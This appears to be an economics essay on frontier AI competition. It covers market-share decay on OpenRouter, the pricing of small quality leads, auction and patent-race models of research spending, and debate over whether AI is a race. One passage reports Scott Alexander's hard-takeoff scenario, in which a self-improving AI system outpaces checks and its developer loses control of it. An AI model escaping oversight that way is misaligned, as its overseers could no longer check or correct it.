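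Here θ_ik is developer i's ability at skill k, and σ converts its advantage over rival j into a chance of winning a comparison. The weight w_k reflects how much the skill counts, and c(x_i) is the cost of the developer's total investment. A developer's gains depend only on how its abilities compare with its rivals'.

Developers may end up with similar models if they turn money into skill in similar ways, but may not if their talents differ. In one example with two developers and two skills, each developer is four times as productive at one skill as at the other and invests only in its stronger skill.

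The paper proves that the overall gap shrinks to zero if investment has sufficiently diminishing returns and followers' improvements keep pace with a fixed share of their remaining gaps. The gap closes because the leader slows down, whereas in Gan's model the leader keeps a steady speed and the gap can settle above zero. But the proof depends on limited spending. A developer can gain at most 1 per period, by winning every comparison, so it has no reason to spend more than that. Actual budgets have multiplied every year and the ECI frontier has kept rising, so the proof gives little reason to expect the real gap to vanish.

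Raman and colleagues analysed LM Arena ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. From July 2024 on, the rating gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61% and the gap to the 50th by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader also grew 2.4-fold, so the crowding is not just a result of each developer releasing more models.

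Developers also improved most where they were weakest. For every 10 points further a developer was behind the best rival in a category, its next release gained 4.8 more points there, after adjusting for the developer's usual progress in that category and for the quarter. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers in the estimate. Chance could explain part of this effect, because a model with an unluckily low rating tends to be followed by one with a higher rating, but the paper's checks suggest that it does not explain all of it. The effect was strongest among weaker models, as one would expect if catching up is easier from further back.

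Developers' models still have different strengths and weaknesses. Raman and colleagues adjusted the ratings for each developer's overall strength and each category's difficulty. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the same relative strength or weakness appeared in every quarter. Cohere, a Canadian developer, was consistently better at creative writing than its overall rating implied, and Anthropic was consistently worse in the English category. Google's and Meta's models were relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations and relatively weak in coding and mathematics. These differences grew at first and then shrank.

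At the same time, use has spread across more model developers. On OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models, the effective number of developers (a count that gives less weight to small ones) rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. Still, 70% of the tokens in the matched data went to models within 150 Elo points of the leader, though that is a wide band, since a model with a 150-point advantage wins about 70% of comparisons. OpenRouter carries only part of the world's AI traffic, and its customers can switch models unusually easily, so they are probably quicker than most to leave a leading model when others catch up.

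## What a lead earns and how fast it loses value

The leading developers are roughly level with each other and four to eight months ahead of the best open-weight models. A lead of that size still earns money, but not for long, because a model earns most of its income soon after release. A follower that is already close gains less each time it halves the remaining gap.

### The price of being slightly better

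When customers can switch freely, a leader can charge for the difference between its model and the next best one, but not for everything its model does:

highest price = follower's price + value of the difference in quality

Suppose a finished task is worth $10 to a customer, and the leader's model finishes 90% of tasks while the follower's finishes 85%. On average, the leader's model is worth $9 per task and the follower's $8.50. If the follower charges $1 per task, the leader can charge up to $1.50. If the follower improves to 89%, the leader's limit drops to $1.10. If running the model costs the leader 80 cents per task, its profit per task falls from 70 cents to 30 cents, although its model is as good as before.

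Anthropic's latest price cut fits this pattern. Its Fable 5.1 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the same prices that OpenRouter's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists for OpenAI's competing model. Mowshowitz called Astra impressive and thought Anthropic's models had compared poorly for a time. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 at $8 and $40. Competition may not explain the whole cut, because the new model also runs up to 30% faster and may be cheaper to serve.

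Developers rarely cut a model's price after release. In early 2025 DeepSeek offered V3 and R1 at about a tenth of the usual price, yet *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* finds that other models' list prices barely moved. Between 2024 and 2026 the price of a given level of capability fell by 71% a year, almost entirely because new models offered more capability for the money.

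The paper reports a median gross margin of 73%, although the rule above implies that two equally good models should earn almost nothing beyond their running costs. Prices can stay above running costs because models have different strengths, switching takes work, and a rival that is short of chips can't take on the leader's customers, however low its price.

### A share that halves in twelve weeks

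The paper measures how quickly a model loses market share. It follows weekly sales of 358 model versions from 41 developers on OpenRouter between February 2024 and October 2026, and takes test scores and list prices from Artificial Analysis. A version's parameters never change, so it works as well in its second year as on its first day, and if it loses share, the cause is almost always a better alternative.

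The paper calculates each version's revenue share by multiplying its tokens by their price and dividing by all paid revenue on the platform. It measures the decline from four weeks after launch, to give customers time to adopt the model. From then, the median frontier version (one in the top tenth for capability at launch) loses half its share in twelve weeks, three quarters in twenty weeks and about 96% in a year.

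The paper's central estimate of this loss is 3.2 log points a year. A loss of x log points leaves a fraction e^(−x) of the original share, so about 4% remains after a year. The plausible range is 2.4 to 3.6 log points a year, which would leave between 9% and 3%.

A simple formula predicts nearly the same rate:

yearly loss = θ·(1 − s)·g

Here g is the yearly growth in rivals' capability, s is the version's own market share, and θ measures how strongly customers respond to capability. The paper estimates θ at 2.74 per standard deviation of capability, so a model one standard deviation better than another attracts about 15 times as much use at the same price. With g at 1.03 standard deviations a year and s at 1.6%, the loss over a year is 2.78 log points, which leaves 6%.

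The paper also found that, on average, rivals' newer models took 84% of the lost share and the developer's own newer models took 14%. The latter figure rises to about a third if customers prefer to stay with one developer. Price cuts on older models accounted for almost none of the loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 18% of paid revenue but had fallen below 1% a year after launch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% in early 2025 and lost three quarters of that within four weeks of its successor's release.

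How fast a model loses share depends on what people use it for:

| Use | Part of classified tokens | Time for a frontier version's share to halve | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 weeks | 3.0 |
| Technology | 22% | 14 weeks | 2.1 |
| Role-play | 10% | 29 weeks | 2.2 |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 weeks | 2.2 |
| Translation | 0.9% | no measurable decline | 1.8 |
| Health | 0.8% | 38 weeks | 1.6 |
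| Trivia | 0.1% | 37 weeks | 0.5 |

By the same estimates, a leader can sell as many tokens as its follower while charging roughly e^(θ·lead/λ) times as much, where λ measures how strongly customers respond to price. The paper's values for λ run from 0.69 to about 2. At the frontier's current speed, a four-month lead would let the leader charge 1.6 to 3.9 times the follower's price, and a two-month lead 1.3 to 2 times. The lower figures are more believable because, according to the paper, 0.69 probably understates how much customers care about price.

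All of this describes customers who can switch models by editing one line of code. Large companies with negotiated contracts do not appear in the data and probably switch more slowly. Users of consumer apps may switch just as fast, because developers usually change the default model on the day of a release.

### How long a model has to pay for itself

A version's revenue can hold up as its share falls if the market grows fast enough. Paid revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale at the end of that year was earning only 8% less. But OpenRouter grew unusually fast. If its paid revenue had grown only as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

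Dean W. Ball claims in Willison that developers recoup much of a model's cost in its first few months, and these figures are consistent with that. In a market that isn't growing, a model whose share halves every twelve weeks earns half of its lifetime revenue in the first twelve weeks. Ball also describes a squeeze on margins. OpenRouter's list prices don't show one, since they mostly stay the same as customers leave, but list prices wouldn't reflect private discounts.

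The paper estimates that, to cover its development cost, a model must have annualized sales of 2.6 to 3.1 times that cost a month after launch. This assumes a 60% margin and revenue that grows about as fast as the leading developers' has. Within a month, a model that cost $1 billion to develop would therefore need sales of about $3 billion a year.

For the ten model versions with rough estimates of training cost, lifetime earnings at that margin ranged from 0.1 to 28 times the cost of the final training run, with a median of 2.6. But OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more than ten times as much on research compute in 2025 as on the final training runs of the models they released that year. On these figures, a typical model earns enough to cover its own training run but only part of the research behind it, and later models have to cover the rest.

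### Why a small advantage might be worth more and more

So far a small difference in quality has meant a small difference in value. That can be wrong when a model has to get many steps right in a row. If it succeeds at each step with probability p, and one failure ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability p^n. For a task of 100 steps:

0.99^100 ≈ 37%

0.995^100 ≈ 61%

Increasing a model's per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% raises its success rate by 24 points and doubles the length of task it completes half the time, from 69 steps to 138. For a small per-step error rate ε, that length is about 0.69/ε steps, so halving the error rate doubles it.

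Whether w exceeds 1 then depends on what longer tasks are worth. If a model's value is proportional to the length of task it can handle, each halving of the error rate adds twice as much value as the one before, so w is 2. More generally, if value grows as length to the power β, w is 2^β, which is above 1 for any positive β. But if customers have no use for tasks beyond some length, w eventually falls below 1.

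A w of 2 would make a large difference only if costs rise slowly. Suppose the first halving is worth 100 times its cost and error rates fall in proportion to reducible loss, which is only an assumption. With a cost ratio of 9, the leaders' rate in the earlier calculation, raising w from 1 to 2 increases the number of worthwhile steps from three to four. With a cost ratio of 3, it increases the number from five to twelve.

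The argument is about approaching perfection, but a follower is only approaching the leader. Suppose the leader's error rate is 0.5% and the follower's is 1%. As the follower repeatedly halves the difference, the task length it can handle rises from 69 steps to 92, 111 and 123. The gains shrink from about 23 steps to 18 and then 12, because matching the leader would bring the follower only to 138 steps. So w is below 1 for the follower even if value is proportional to task length.

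Customers can also make up for a weaker model by checking its work. If they discover failures only at the end of a 100-step task and then start again, the model that is 99% reliable at each step needs 273 steps on average to finish, and the one that is 99.5% reliable needs 165, so the weaker model needs 65% more work. A reliable check at the halfway point lowers these averages to 165 and 128, a difference of 29%. Models that notice and correct their own mistakes would narrow the difference further, though some work is hard to check.

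### What customers have paid

Revenue has grown fast enough to make a high w plausible. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May 2026 (Futurum Group, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*). It passed $65 billion by the end of July (Reuters, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026) and reached about $81 billion on 31 October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). In its filing, Anthropic also warned that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, 2026).

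Most of this money comes from businesses. According to Sacra, a research firm, about 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 in a year brought in 74% of Anthropic's revenue, and the five largest brought in about a quarter. Customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much as they had then. Coding agents helped business customers account for more than half of OpenAI's revenue for the first time in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026).

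A ninefold rise in spending by existing customers could mean that better models are taking over longer and more valuable tasks, or that companies tried AI in one department and then bought it for the rest. Aggregate revenue figures are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

Other evidence counts against the idea that small advantages became more valuable as agents took on longer work. That should have made customers more responsive to capability, but on OpenRouter θ, which measures this response, fell from 3.19 before May 2025 to 2.56 afterwards. Anthropic also does not expect most work to justify its best model, Fable, which costs twice as much as Opus (Vonk, *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, 2026). It steers most coding and knowledge work to Opus 5.5 and offers Fable for the most ambitious technical tasks (TrustList, *Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026).

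Revenue also didn't shift much between the two leaders when their relative quality changed. Anthropic's revenue still grew 45% to $16.8 billion in the third quarter, during the rough patch that Mowshowitz describes. OpenAI's grew nearly 50% to $10 billion as demand for its newer models picked up (The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*), but the company remains far from profitable, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

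OpenAI's annualized revenue then stayed at about $50 billion through October and November (EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026)), even though its best public model was level with Anthropic's on the ECI at the end of that period. Futurum Group notes that Anthropic's method of reporting sales produces higher figures, which explains part of the $31 billion difference between the companies. Still, matching a competitor on the index does not guarantee equal or steadily rising revenue.

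### Income that outlasts a lead

A developer's income and its place on the ECI both last longer than those of any one model. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimates that when a release puts a developer ahead of the average of the five leading developers, the advantage shrinks by 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, halving in 12 to 17 months. The extra revenue shows no measurable decline over the first year, though both estimates are imprecise. A developer that stopped releasing models would lose its position far faster, at about 2.07 log points a year, which would leave about 13% of it after one year.

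Habit and the work of switching explain some of this persistence. Even on OpenRouter, customers take about five and a half weeks to make half of their adjustment to a new release. Google and DeepSeek each raised the low launch price of a popular model after customers had adopted it. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes says Anthropic needs to become so embedded in its clients' work that switching would be almost impossible.

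A new frontier model is typically among an application's ten most-used models within a week of reaching OpenRouter. Business customers resist high bills. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) includes a consultant's account of a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" and said that some open models were just as good.

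Distribution helps a developer keep its customers. A company with its own app can move users to a new model without having to compete for them again. Anthropic has about 40 million smaller customers, according to Sacra, but they bring in only 26% of its revenue.

User data is a more doubtful advantage. Records of real work could help a developer train its next model, but businesses may not want to share them. Mowshowitz lists data-retention issues with Fable among the reasons for Anthropic's weaker third quarter.

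Computing capacity is probably the most durable advantage while chips are scarce, because a follower needs chips both to train a model and to serve customers. Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases when it filed in November, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes. But if chips become plentiful, rivals can serve the leader's customers too, and Anthropic will still have to pay for the capacity it has reserved.

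### Estimating the value ratio

The demand figures from OpenRouter make it possible to estimate w directly. Suppose that a follower competes with two equally capable leaders at the same price, and that open-weight models and other alternatives would have 19% of the market if all three developers were level. Each developer would then have 27%, as in the paper's own example. With θ at 2.74 and the frontier's current speed, the follower's share grows as follows:

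| Follower's gap | Market share after the step | Gain in percentage points | Value ratio w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 8 months | 5% | 4.5 | – |
| 8 to 4 months | 13% | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| 4 to 2 months | 19% | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 to 1 months | 23% | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| 1 to ½ month | 25% | 2.1 | 0.6 |

A follower that is far behind has few customers, so closing the first eight months of the gap earns it less than closing the next four, and w starts above 1. Once the follower is within four months, each halving of the gap is worth less than the one before, and w approaches 1/2, the value in the earlier worked example. This is because market share rises almost in proportion to the months closed when the gap is very small, so closing half as many months earns about half as much. If customers cared twice as much about capability, the pattern would move down by one row, but w would still approach 1/2.

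The calculation assumes a market of constant size and customers who switch easily. A growing market raises the value of every later step. Customers who switch slowly would reduce what a follower gains by catching up, at least at first. For w to stay above 1 all the way to the frontier, almost everyone would have to buy the best model, however small its advantage, and OpenRouter's customers do not behave that way.

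Moving the frontier itself could still become more valuable. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew by $8 billion in 2025 and by $72 billion in the first ten months of 2026. These increases set only an upper limit on w for the leader in those periods, because part of the growth came from new customers, new products and extra computing capacity.

Pulling ahead also earns a developer more than catching up does. In the same example, a developer that catches up from three and a half months behind gains 13 percentage points of the market, from 14% to 27%. If it then gets three and a half months ahead, it gains another 19 points.

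## Why developers keep spending when the lead is small

A developer earns more by pulling ahead than by catching up, but only one can be ahead at a time, so if several spend heavily to take the lead, most will never hold it. Economists have studied such contests since the 1970s, and their theories disagree on whether a contestant should keep spending. The answer depends largely on whether the prize is one large reward for finishing first or sales that continue for as long as a company has a competitive product.

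### When everyone pays and one wins

In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays its bid but only the highest bidder gets the prize. Economists use it to model research races because a company that loses a race can't recover what it spent on research. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) analyzes how bidders behave when they all know what the prize is worth.

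Suppose two companies make sealed bids for a prize worth V to each of them. Neither can settle on a fixed bid, because the other would bid slightly more. In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its own plan, each picks its bid at random, with every amount from 0 to V equally likely. A bid of x then wins with probability x/V, and its expected profit is

(x/V)·V − x = 0

Suppose two equally strong companies compete for a $100 billion prize, and both pay their bids but only the higher bidder wins. In equilibrium, every bid from zero to $100 billion has the same expected profit, which is zero, so neither company has a reason to favour one. Each spends $50 billion on average, so together they spend the full value of the prize on average. In half of such contests, they spend more than that. Adding equally strong bidders doesn't change the expected total.

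Bidders spend less when they are unequal than when they are evenly matched. In the table, the prize is worth $100 billion to the stronger company. A lower value for the weaker company can reflect less efficient research, which has the same effect in the model as a smaller prize.

| Worth to the weaker company | Stronger company's average spending | Weaker company's average spending | Chance that the weaker company bids nothing | Stronger company's average profit |
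|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | 0% | $0 |
| $80 billion | $40 billion | $32 billion | 20% | $20 billion |
| $50 billion | $25 billion | $12.5 billion | 50% | $50 billion |
| $20 billion | $10 billion | $2 billion | 80% | $80 billion |

On this theory, rivals spend the most when they are equally strong, so huge budgets and tiny leads should occur together. Anthropic and OpenAI are about level on the ECI.

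Developers are competing for a smaller prize than in the auction, because a developer in second place still has customers. In the earlier example based on OpenRouter, going from three and a half months behind to three and a half months ahead gained a developer 32 percentage points of the market. Developers also see one another's models and respond, so the contest is more like an auction with open, rising bids than one where each bidder makes a single secret bid.

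### Paying more than a dollar for a dollar

Shubik (1971), in *The Dollar Auction game*, described an auction in which the highest bidder wins a dollar and the two highest bidders both pay what they bid. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) works through what happens when the bidding reaches the value of the prize. Bidder A has bid 95 cents and bidder B has bid $1. If A stops now, it loses 95 cents. If it bids $1.05 and wins, it loses only 5 cents, so it bids. B can now lose $1 by stopping or 10 cents by winning at $1.10, so B bids too. Shubik reported that total payments of three to five dollars were not uncommon.

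A can have good reason to keep bidding without committing the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing because one has already spent so much. A has to pay its 95 cents whatever it does. Raising the bid to $1.05 costs another 10 cents and gives A a chance of winning a dollar, so the raise is worthwhile if B is more than 10% likely to stop. The same calculation applies at $4.95. The money already spent matters because A can now win the dollar for 10 cents more, whereas a newcomer would have to pay the full $1.05.

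Shubik thought that even rational bidders would pay more than the prize was worth. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, proved that in equilibrium they don't, at least on average. In one equilibrium, the bidder who is behind raises with probability

1 − 2δ/v

where δ is the size of a raise and v is the value of the prize. With 5-cent raises and a dollar, that is 90%, which leaves exactly the 10% chance of stopping that makes a raise break even. If two bidders start from 5 and 10 cents and follow this rule, their total payments pass $1 in about 39% of games and $3 in about 5%.

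Ødegaard and Zheng suggest that real bidders escalate because they can't coordinate. The game has many equilibria, including one in which one person bids 5 cents and nobody bids against them, and the bidders have no way to agree on which one to play. That may explain why bidding wars start, but it doesn't easily explain why totals of three dollars or more should be common. The setting may contribute, since Shubik recommended playing at a party, when spirits are high and few people are calculating.

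A third bidder changes the game because it can wait while the other two exhaust themselves, or overtake both with a single bid. In the three-bidder equilibria that Ødegaard and Zheng analyse, the lowest bidder keeps trying to catch up until it falls a certain distance behind. It then gives up, and the other two stop as well. All three can expect to keep some of the prize's value.

In the dollar auctions at Shubik's parties, each raise cost 10 cents, but a frontier developer's next generation of models may cost three times as much as the last. Suppose the prize is worth $30 billion and the instalments are $1, $3, $9, $27 and $81 billion. To justify the first four, a developer needs at least a 3%, 10%, 30% and 90% chance, respectively, that its rival will stop. Nothing could justify the fifth, even for a developer that had already spent $40 billion, because it exceeds the value of the prize.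 Two rivals could still spend $80 billion between them on a $30 billion prize, but they could not go on forever unless the prize grew. If both can see where the bidding has to end, they can reason backwards from that point, which is how earlier theorists showed that a known budget limit prevents escalation.

Long-term contracts make AI more like the dollar auction. Once a developer has committed to paying for chips, as Anthropic has, another round of experiments on them costs little extra beyond the sales it loses by not using them to serve customers.

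### When a follower should give up

In a patent race, the first company to make a discovery takes the whole reward. In 1983, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a follower with a decent chance of winning may still do better to quit at once, however small the leader's head start.

In the first model, a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with the research it has already done. One firm working alone would make a profit, but if two firms both continued until the discovery, both would expect a loss. The firm that started earlier reaches the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival first. It will never quit after that, so the follower, which hasn't reached that point, has to quit. The follower can foresee this and save its money by quitting at the start, even though the discovery depends partly on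 luck and it might have won almost as often as the leader.

The argument fails if the leader can't be sure of staying ahead. In a race with several stages, a lucky breakthrough in an early stage can put the follower in front. A delay in learning about each other's progress can also let a follower catch up before the leader reacts.

Fudenberg and colleagues model the case with a delay. In each period, a firm can stand still, take one step, or sprint two steps at more than twice the cost of one, without seeing its rival's current choice. If the firms are level and the finish is near enough, both sprint. A firm two or more steps behind quits, and the leader then slows to one step per period. A firm one step behind sometimes sprints and sometimes quits.

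For example, suppose the prize is $20 billion, a single step costs $1 billion and a two-step sprint costs $4 billion. The leader is one step from the finish and the follower is two. If both arrive in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles a tie. If the leader were certain to take a single step, the follower would sprint for the tie. If the leader were certain to sprint, the follower would quit, and a single step would have been enough for the leader to win. So in equilibrium both are unpredictable. The leader sprints 60% of the time and otherwise takes a single step. The follower sprints 30% of the time and otherwise quits, and on average it gains nothing by staying in.

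In two 1987 models of races with an uncertain outcome, the leader tries harder than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap narrows. Harris and Vickers found this in *Racing with Uncertainty*, and Grossman and Shapiro found it in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, where the race has two stages and both firms step up their research if the follower catches up. In an earlier model without that uncertainty, *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), Harris and Vickers found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival.

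These models fit Anthropic and OpenAI well, since the two companies are level and both multiply their budgets every year. They fit the followers less well, because they predict that developers visibly months behind should have quit by now, yet Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese companies are still training new AI systems.

Developers may be hoping to leapfrog their rivals. Reasoning models opened a new stage of the race in 2024, and another new technique could open the next. Developers also keep some of their best models secret, so a follower can't tell exactly how far behind it is. In the model of Fudenberg and colleagues, this uncertainty keeps followers in the race. As the delay in learning about a rival's progress shrinks to zero, even a follower that is only slightly behind drops out.

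More likely, followers keep spending because they don't have to win. Unlike the runner-up in a patent race, who earns nothing, the developer of a slightly weaker language model can still sell it, especially at a lower price or in a country such as China where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The number of followers still spending is therefore evidence against treating AI as a race for a single prize. It isn't conclusive, because a rich parent company or a hopeful investor can keep a follower going for years after it should have quit.

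In this model, a larger prize makes tied firms research intensely for a longer part of the race, and much of the extra research duplicates the rival's work. The larger prize doesn't bring a follower that is two steps behind back into the race.

### Escaping a level rival

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) models a race with no finish line, in which two firms in an industry keep improving their technology one step at a time. The leader can't get more than one step ahead, because each time it advances, the follower copies its previous technology for free.

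A firm's reason to do research is the difference between its profit afterwards and its profit now. If two level firms compete so fiercely on price that neither earns anything, the first to get ahead gains the leader's entire profit. A follower in the same industry has less to look forward to, since catching up only brings it into a price war. The rates at which the firms make advances through their own research are

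level firm: n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h

follower: n₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2π) − h − n₀

Here π is the leader's profit and h is the rate at which a follower would catch up by copying alone. Δ measures how fiercely level firms compete. It is 1 if they earn nothing and 1/2 if they collude and split the leader's profit equally.

With π at 0.5 and h at 0.2, a level firm's research rate rises from 0.53 under full collusion to 0.82 under the fiercest competition, while a follower's falls from 0.42 to 0.29. A level firm does more research than a follower in both cases, but the difference is much larger when competition is fierce.

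The leader in this model does no research, because free copying would prevent it from getting further ahead. In the patent-race models above, the leader tries harder than the follower. AI leaders keep doing research, which makes sense if followers need months to copy them. But easier copying should still weaken the incentive to get ahead, since a developer that expects rivals to distil its next model quickly has less reason to pay for it. In this model, under fierce competition, raising h from 0.2 to 1 halves the research rate of a firm that is level with its rival, to 0.41.

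The paper's evidence comes from 311 British companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. Aghion and colleagues counted the companies' patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. Patenting rose with competition, peaked where profits averaged about 5% of sales, and then fell. Policy changes, such as privatisation and the European single market, helped them separate the effect of competition on innovation from the effect of innovation on competition. But the result concerns whole industries and doesn't establish that the extra research was worth its cost to the firms that paid for it.

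Developers with similarly capable models don't seem to be competing as fiercely as they could, since their prices on OpenRouter are well above running costs. They have some reason to try to get ahead of one another, but less than they would if their prices only covered those costs.

### Why a bigger market may not hold more developers

The economist John Sutton offers a reason for spending to rise with sales. His *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* uses the term "exogenous sunk costs" for the costs of entering an industry that are the same for everyone, such as a basic factory. "Endogenous sunk costs" are those a company chooses, because it can always spend more on research or advertising to make its product more attractive. Sutton first studied these costs in the European food industry, where the main endogenous cost was advertising, according to Times Higher Education's *Technological concentrations*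 (2000).

In a hypothetical AI market with $50 billion in annual sales, developers keep 60% of sales after running costs, and a competitive model costs $10 billion a year to develop. The remaining $30 billion can support three developers. If annual sales grow to $500 billion and development still costs $10 billion, the market can support thirty.

But the larger market also makes more improvements worth developing. An improvement that attracts an extra 5% of sales used to bring in $1.5 billion after running costs and now brings in $15 billion, so it has become worth developing even if it costs $5 billion. Rivals make the same calculation, so every developer spends more, and a newcomer has to match that spending. If development costs reach $100 billion, the market has room for three developers again. Shaked and Sutton argue in *Product Differentiation and Industrial Structure* (1987) that some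 industries must stay concentrated in this way however large the economy becomes.

Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, found support for most of Sutton's theory across a range of markets. Where companies couldn't compete by raising research or advertising budgets, minimum concentration was lower, and it fell faster as markets grew.

The theory depends on companies improving quality through fixed costs, which they pay once however much they sell. According to Berry and Waldfogel's *Product Quality and Market Size*, if quality instead raises the cost of every unit, products of many qualities can exist side by side at different prices, and the market fragments as it grows.

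Training an AI model is a fixed cost, while letting it reason for longer makes every answer more expensive. This combination could explain why OpenRouter's revenue is about as concentrated as if three developers split it equally, even as its customers spread their use over more and more developers.

Sutton's theory also explains why the spending that Stancil described as a "bonfire of cash" has not ruined the industry. Spending grows because the market grows. It gives no company a permanent lead, but it keeps the number of serious competitors small, and each of them can cover its costs if it guesses the size of the market correctly.

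### Whether there is a finish line

The patent-race models require a finish line, unlike those of Sutton and of Aghion and colleagues. Writers on AI policy disagree about whether the AI race has one, though they mostly write about competition between countries.

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, published on Astral Codex Ten before GPT-5, Scott Alexander argues that the races for electricity, cars and computers barely changed the balance of power. Edison, Ford and Jobs got rich, but other companies and countries soon had the technology too. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. Alexander compares AI to the stealth bomber, because a country that is two years behind still has AI that is only slightly worse.

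His one exception is a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system passes some threshold and then improves itself enormously within days. He doubted this would happen, because computing power is often the limiting resource. If it did, he thought the winner would probably lose control of the system, since there would be no time to check each new version. A hard takeoff would therefore give the race a definite end but make winning it much less attractive.

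This is a good argument against treating AI as a race between countries. The commercial motive remains, though, since the inventors in his examples did get rich. A slightly worse AI matters a great deal to a company whose customers can leave within weeks.

US officials describe the AI race as having a finish line. The White House's AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race," compares the contest with China to the space race. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the space race had an endpoint, planting a flag on the Moon, whereas a country could win the AI race for good only by permanently disabling its rival through conquest or the threat of annihilation. They concede that leads in advanced chip-making machines and stealth aircraft have lasted for decades, but those leads depend on factories and craft knowledge that are hard to copy, while AI methods spread quickly.

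*AI Race*, an article by Prasad and Welch in the ChinaTalk newsletter, argues that AI has no clear finish line, so being ahead of a rival matters all the time. Prasad and Welch call this an indefinite race, unlike a marathon, where it doesn't matter who is ahead halfway. Their example is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War, in which either side could respond to the other's new ships but neither could safely remain weaker for long. They argue that if China drew level with the United States and expected to fall behind again, its leaders might feel they had to act against Taiwan now or never.

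The two sides disagree about what a temporary lead is worth, and neither argument depends on the race having a finish line. Arbel and Tokson think the rewards are minimal, while Prasad and Welch think a lead could prevent a war. Prasad and Welch's view is hard to test because it depends on how Chinese leaders would respond to a gap of a few months that they couldn't measure precisely. Sales are a much better test of what a lead is worth to companies. They suggest that staying ahead of rivals matters, since customers soon leave a model that rivals have overtaken.

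Katja Grace, who writes the blog World Spirit Sock Puppet, argued in April 2026 that people can race without being in a race. She imagines chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but the event isn't a chess tournament, so their strategy is a mistake. Similarly, the fact that AI developers are moving fast doesn't prove that speed serves their interests. Grace thinks the distinction matters because people use the supposed race to excuse risks to others and dismiss attempts at coordination.

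The naval race is better evidence for her argument than for Prasad and Welch's. An editor's note in their article says that navies had invested too little in submarines before the First World War, and that the importance of aircraft carriers in the Second came as a shock. Both sides had judged their strength by the wrong ships. AI developers could make a similar mistake if they pay for small gains on benchmarks while customers care more about price or reliability.

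Grace's distinction also exposes a weakness in inferring developers' motives from their behaviour. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models developers who share a risk of disaster and finds that competition for the prize explains most of the racing. But Gan assumes that developers put half of their compute into research and sets the strength of the competition at whatever level makes that choice rational. If the developers are making a mistake, it would therefore appear in the model as a large prize.

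### Rational spending and the trap

In the all-pay auction, each company's spending makes sense given what the other does, but both would do better if both spent less. If the two companies competing for $100 billion could commit to halving every bid, each would win as often as before and expect a profit of $25 billion instead of none. But if only one company halved its bids, it would usually lose.

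Whether AI developers are in that position depends on whether their spending changes the size of the prize. Bids in an auction only determine who wins the prize, but research on AI models also improves the product, which can attract customers who would otherwise have bought nothing. If two developers both halved their research, each might keep its share of the market, but the market might be much smaller.

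Anthropic's accounts fit Sutton's theory better than they fit an auction for a fixed prize. Its compute spending fell from about 150% of revenue in 2025 to 58% in the third quarter of 2026, whereas that percentage should have risen if developers were bidding ever more for a fixed prize. OpenAI's revenue was also growing quickly over the same period, so Anthropic was not simply taking revenue from its main rival.

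OpenAI is closer to the trap. Its planned compute spending for 2026 is about equal to its annualized revenue, which stayed flat through October and November. A company in this position has a strong reason to pay for one more model, because stopping would lose it the customers that its earlier spending won. Bidder A reasoned the same way at 95 cents, and the reasoning is sound only if the next model has a good enough chance of bringing in more than it costs.

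Developers' statements fit a race without a finish line, in which the aim is to stay ahead of rivals. Gan reports that some in the industry object to proposals for restraint because a developer that slows its research may lose commercial leadership to a rival. That reason would hold even if no model ever improved itself.

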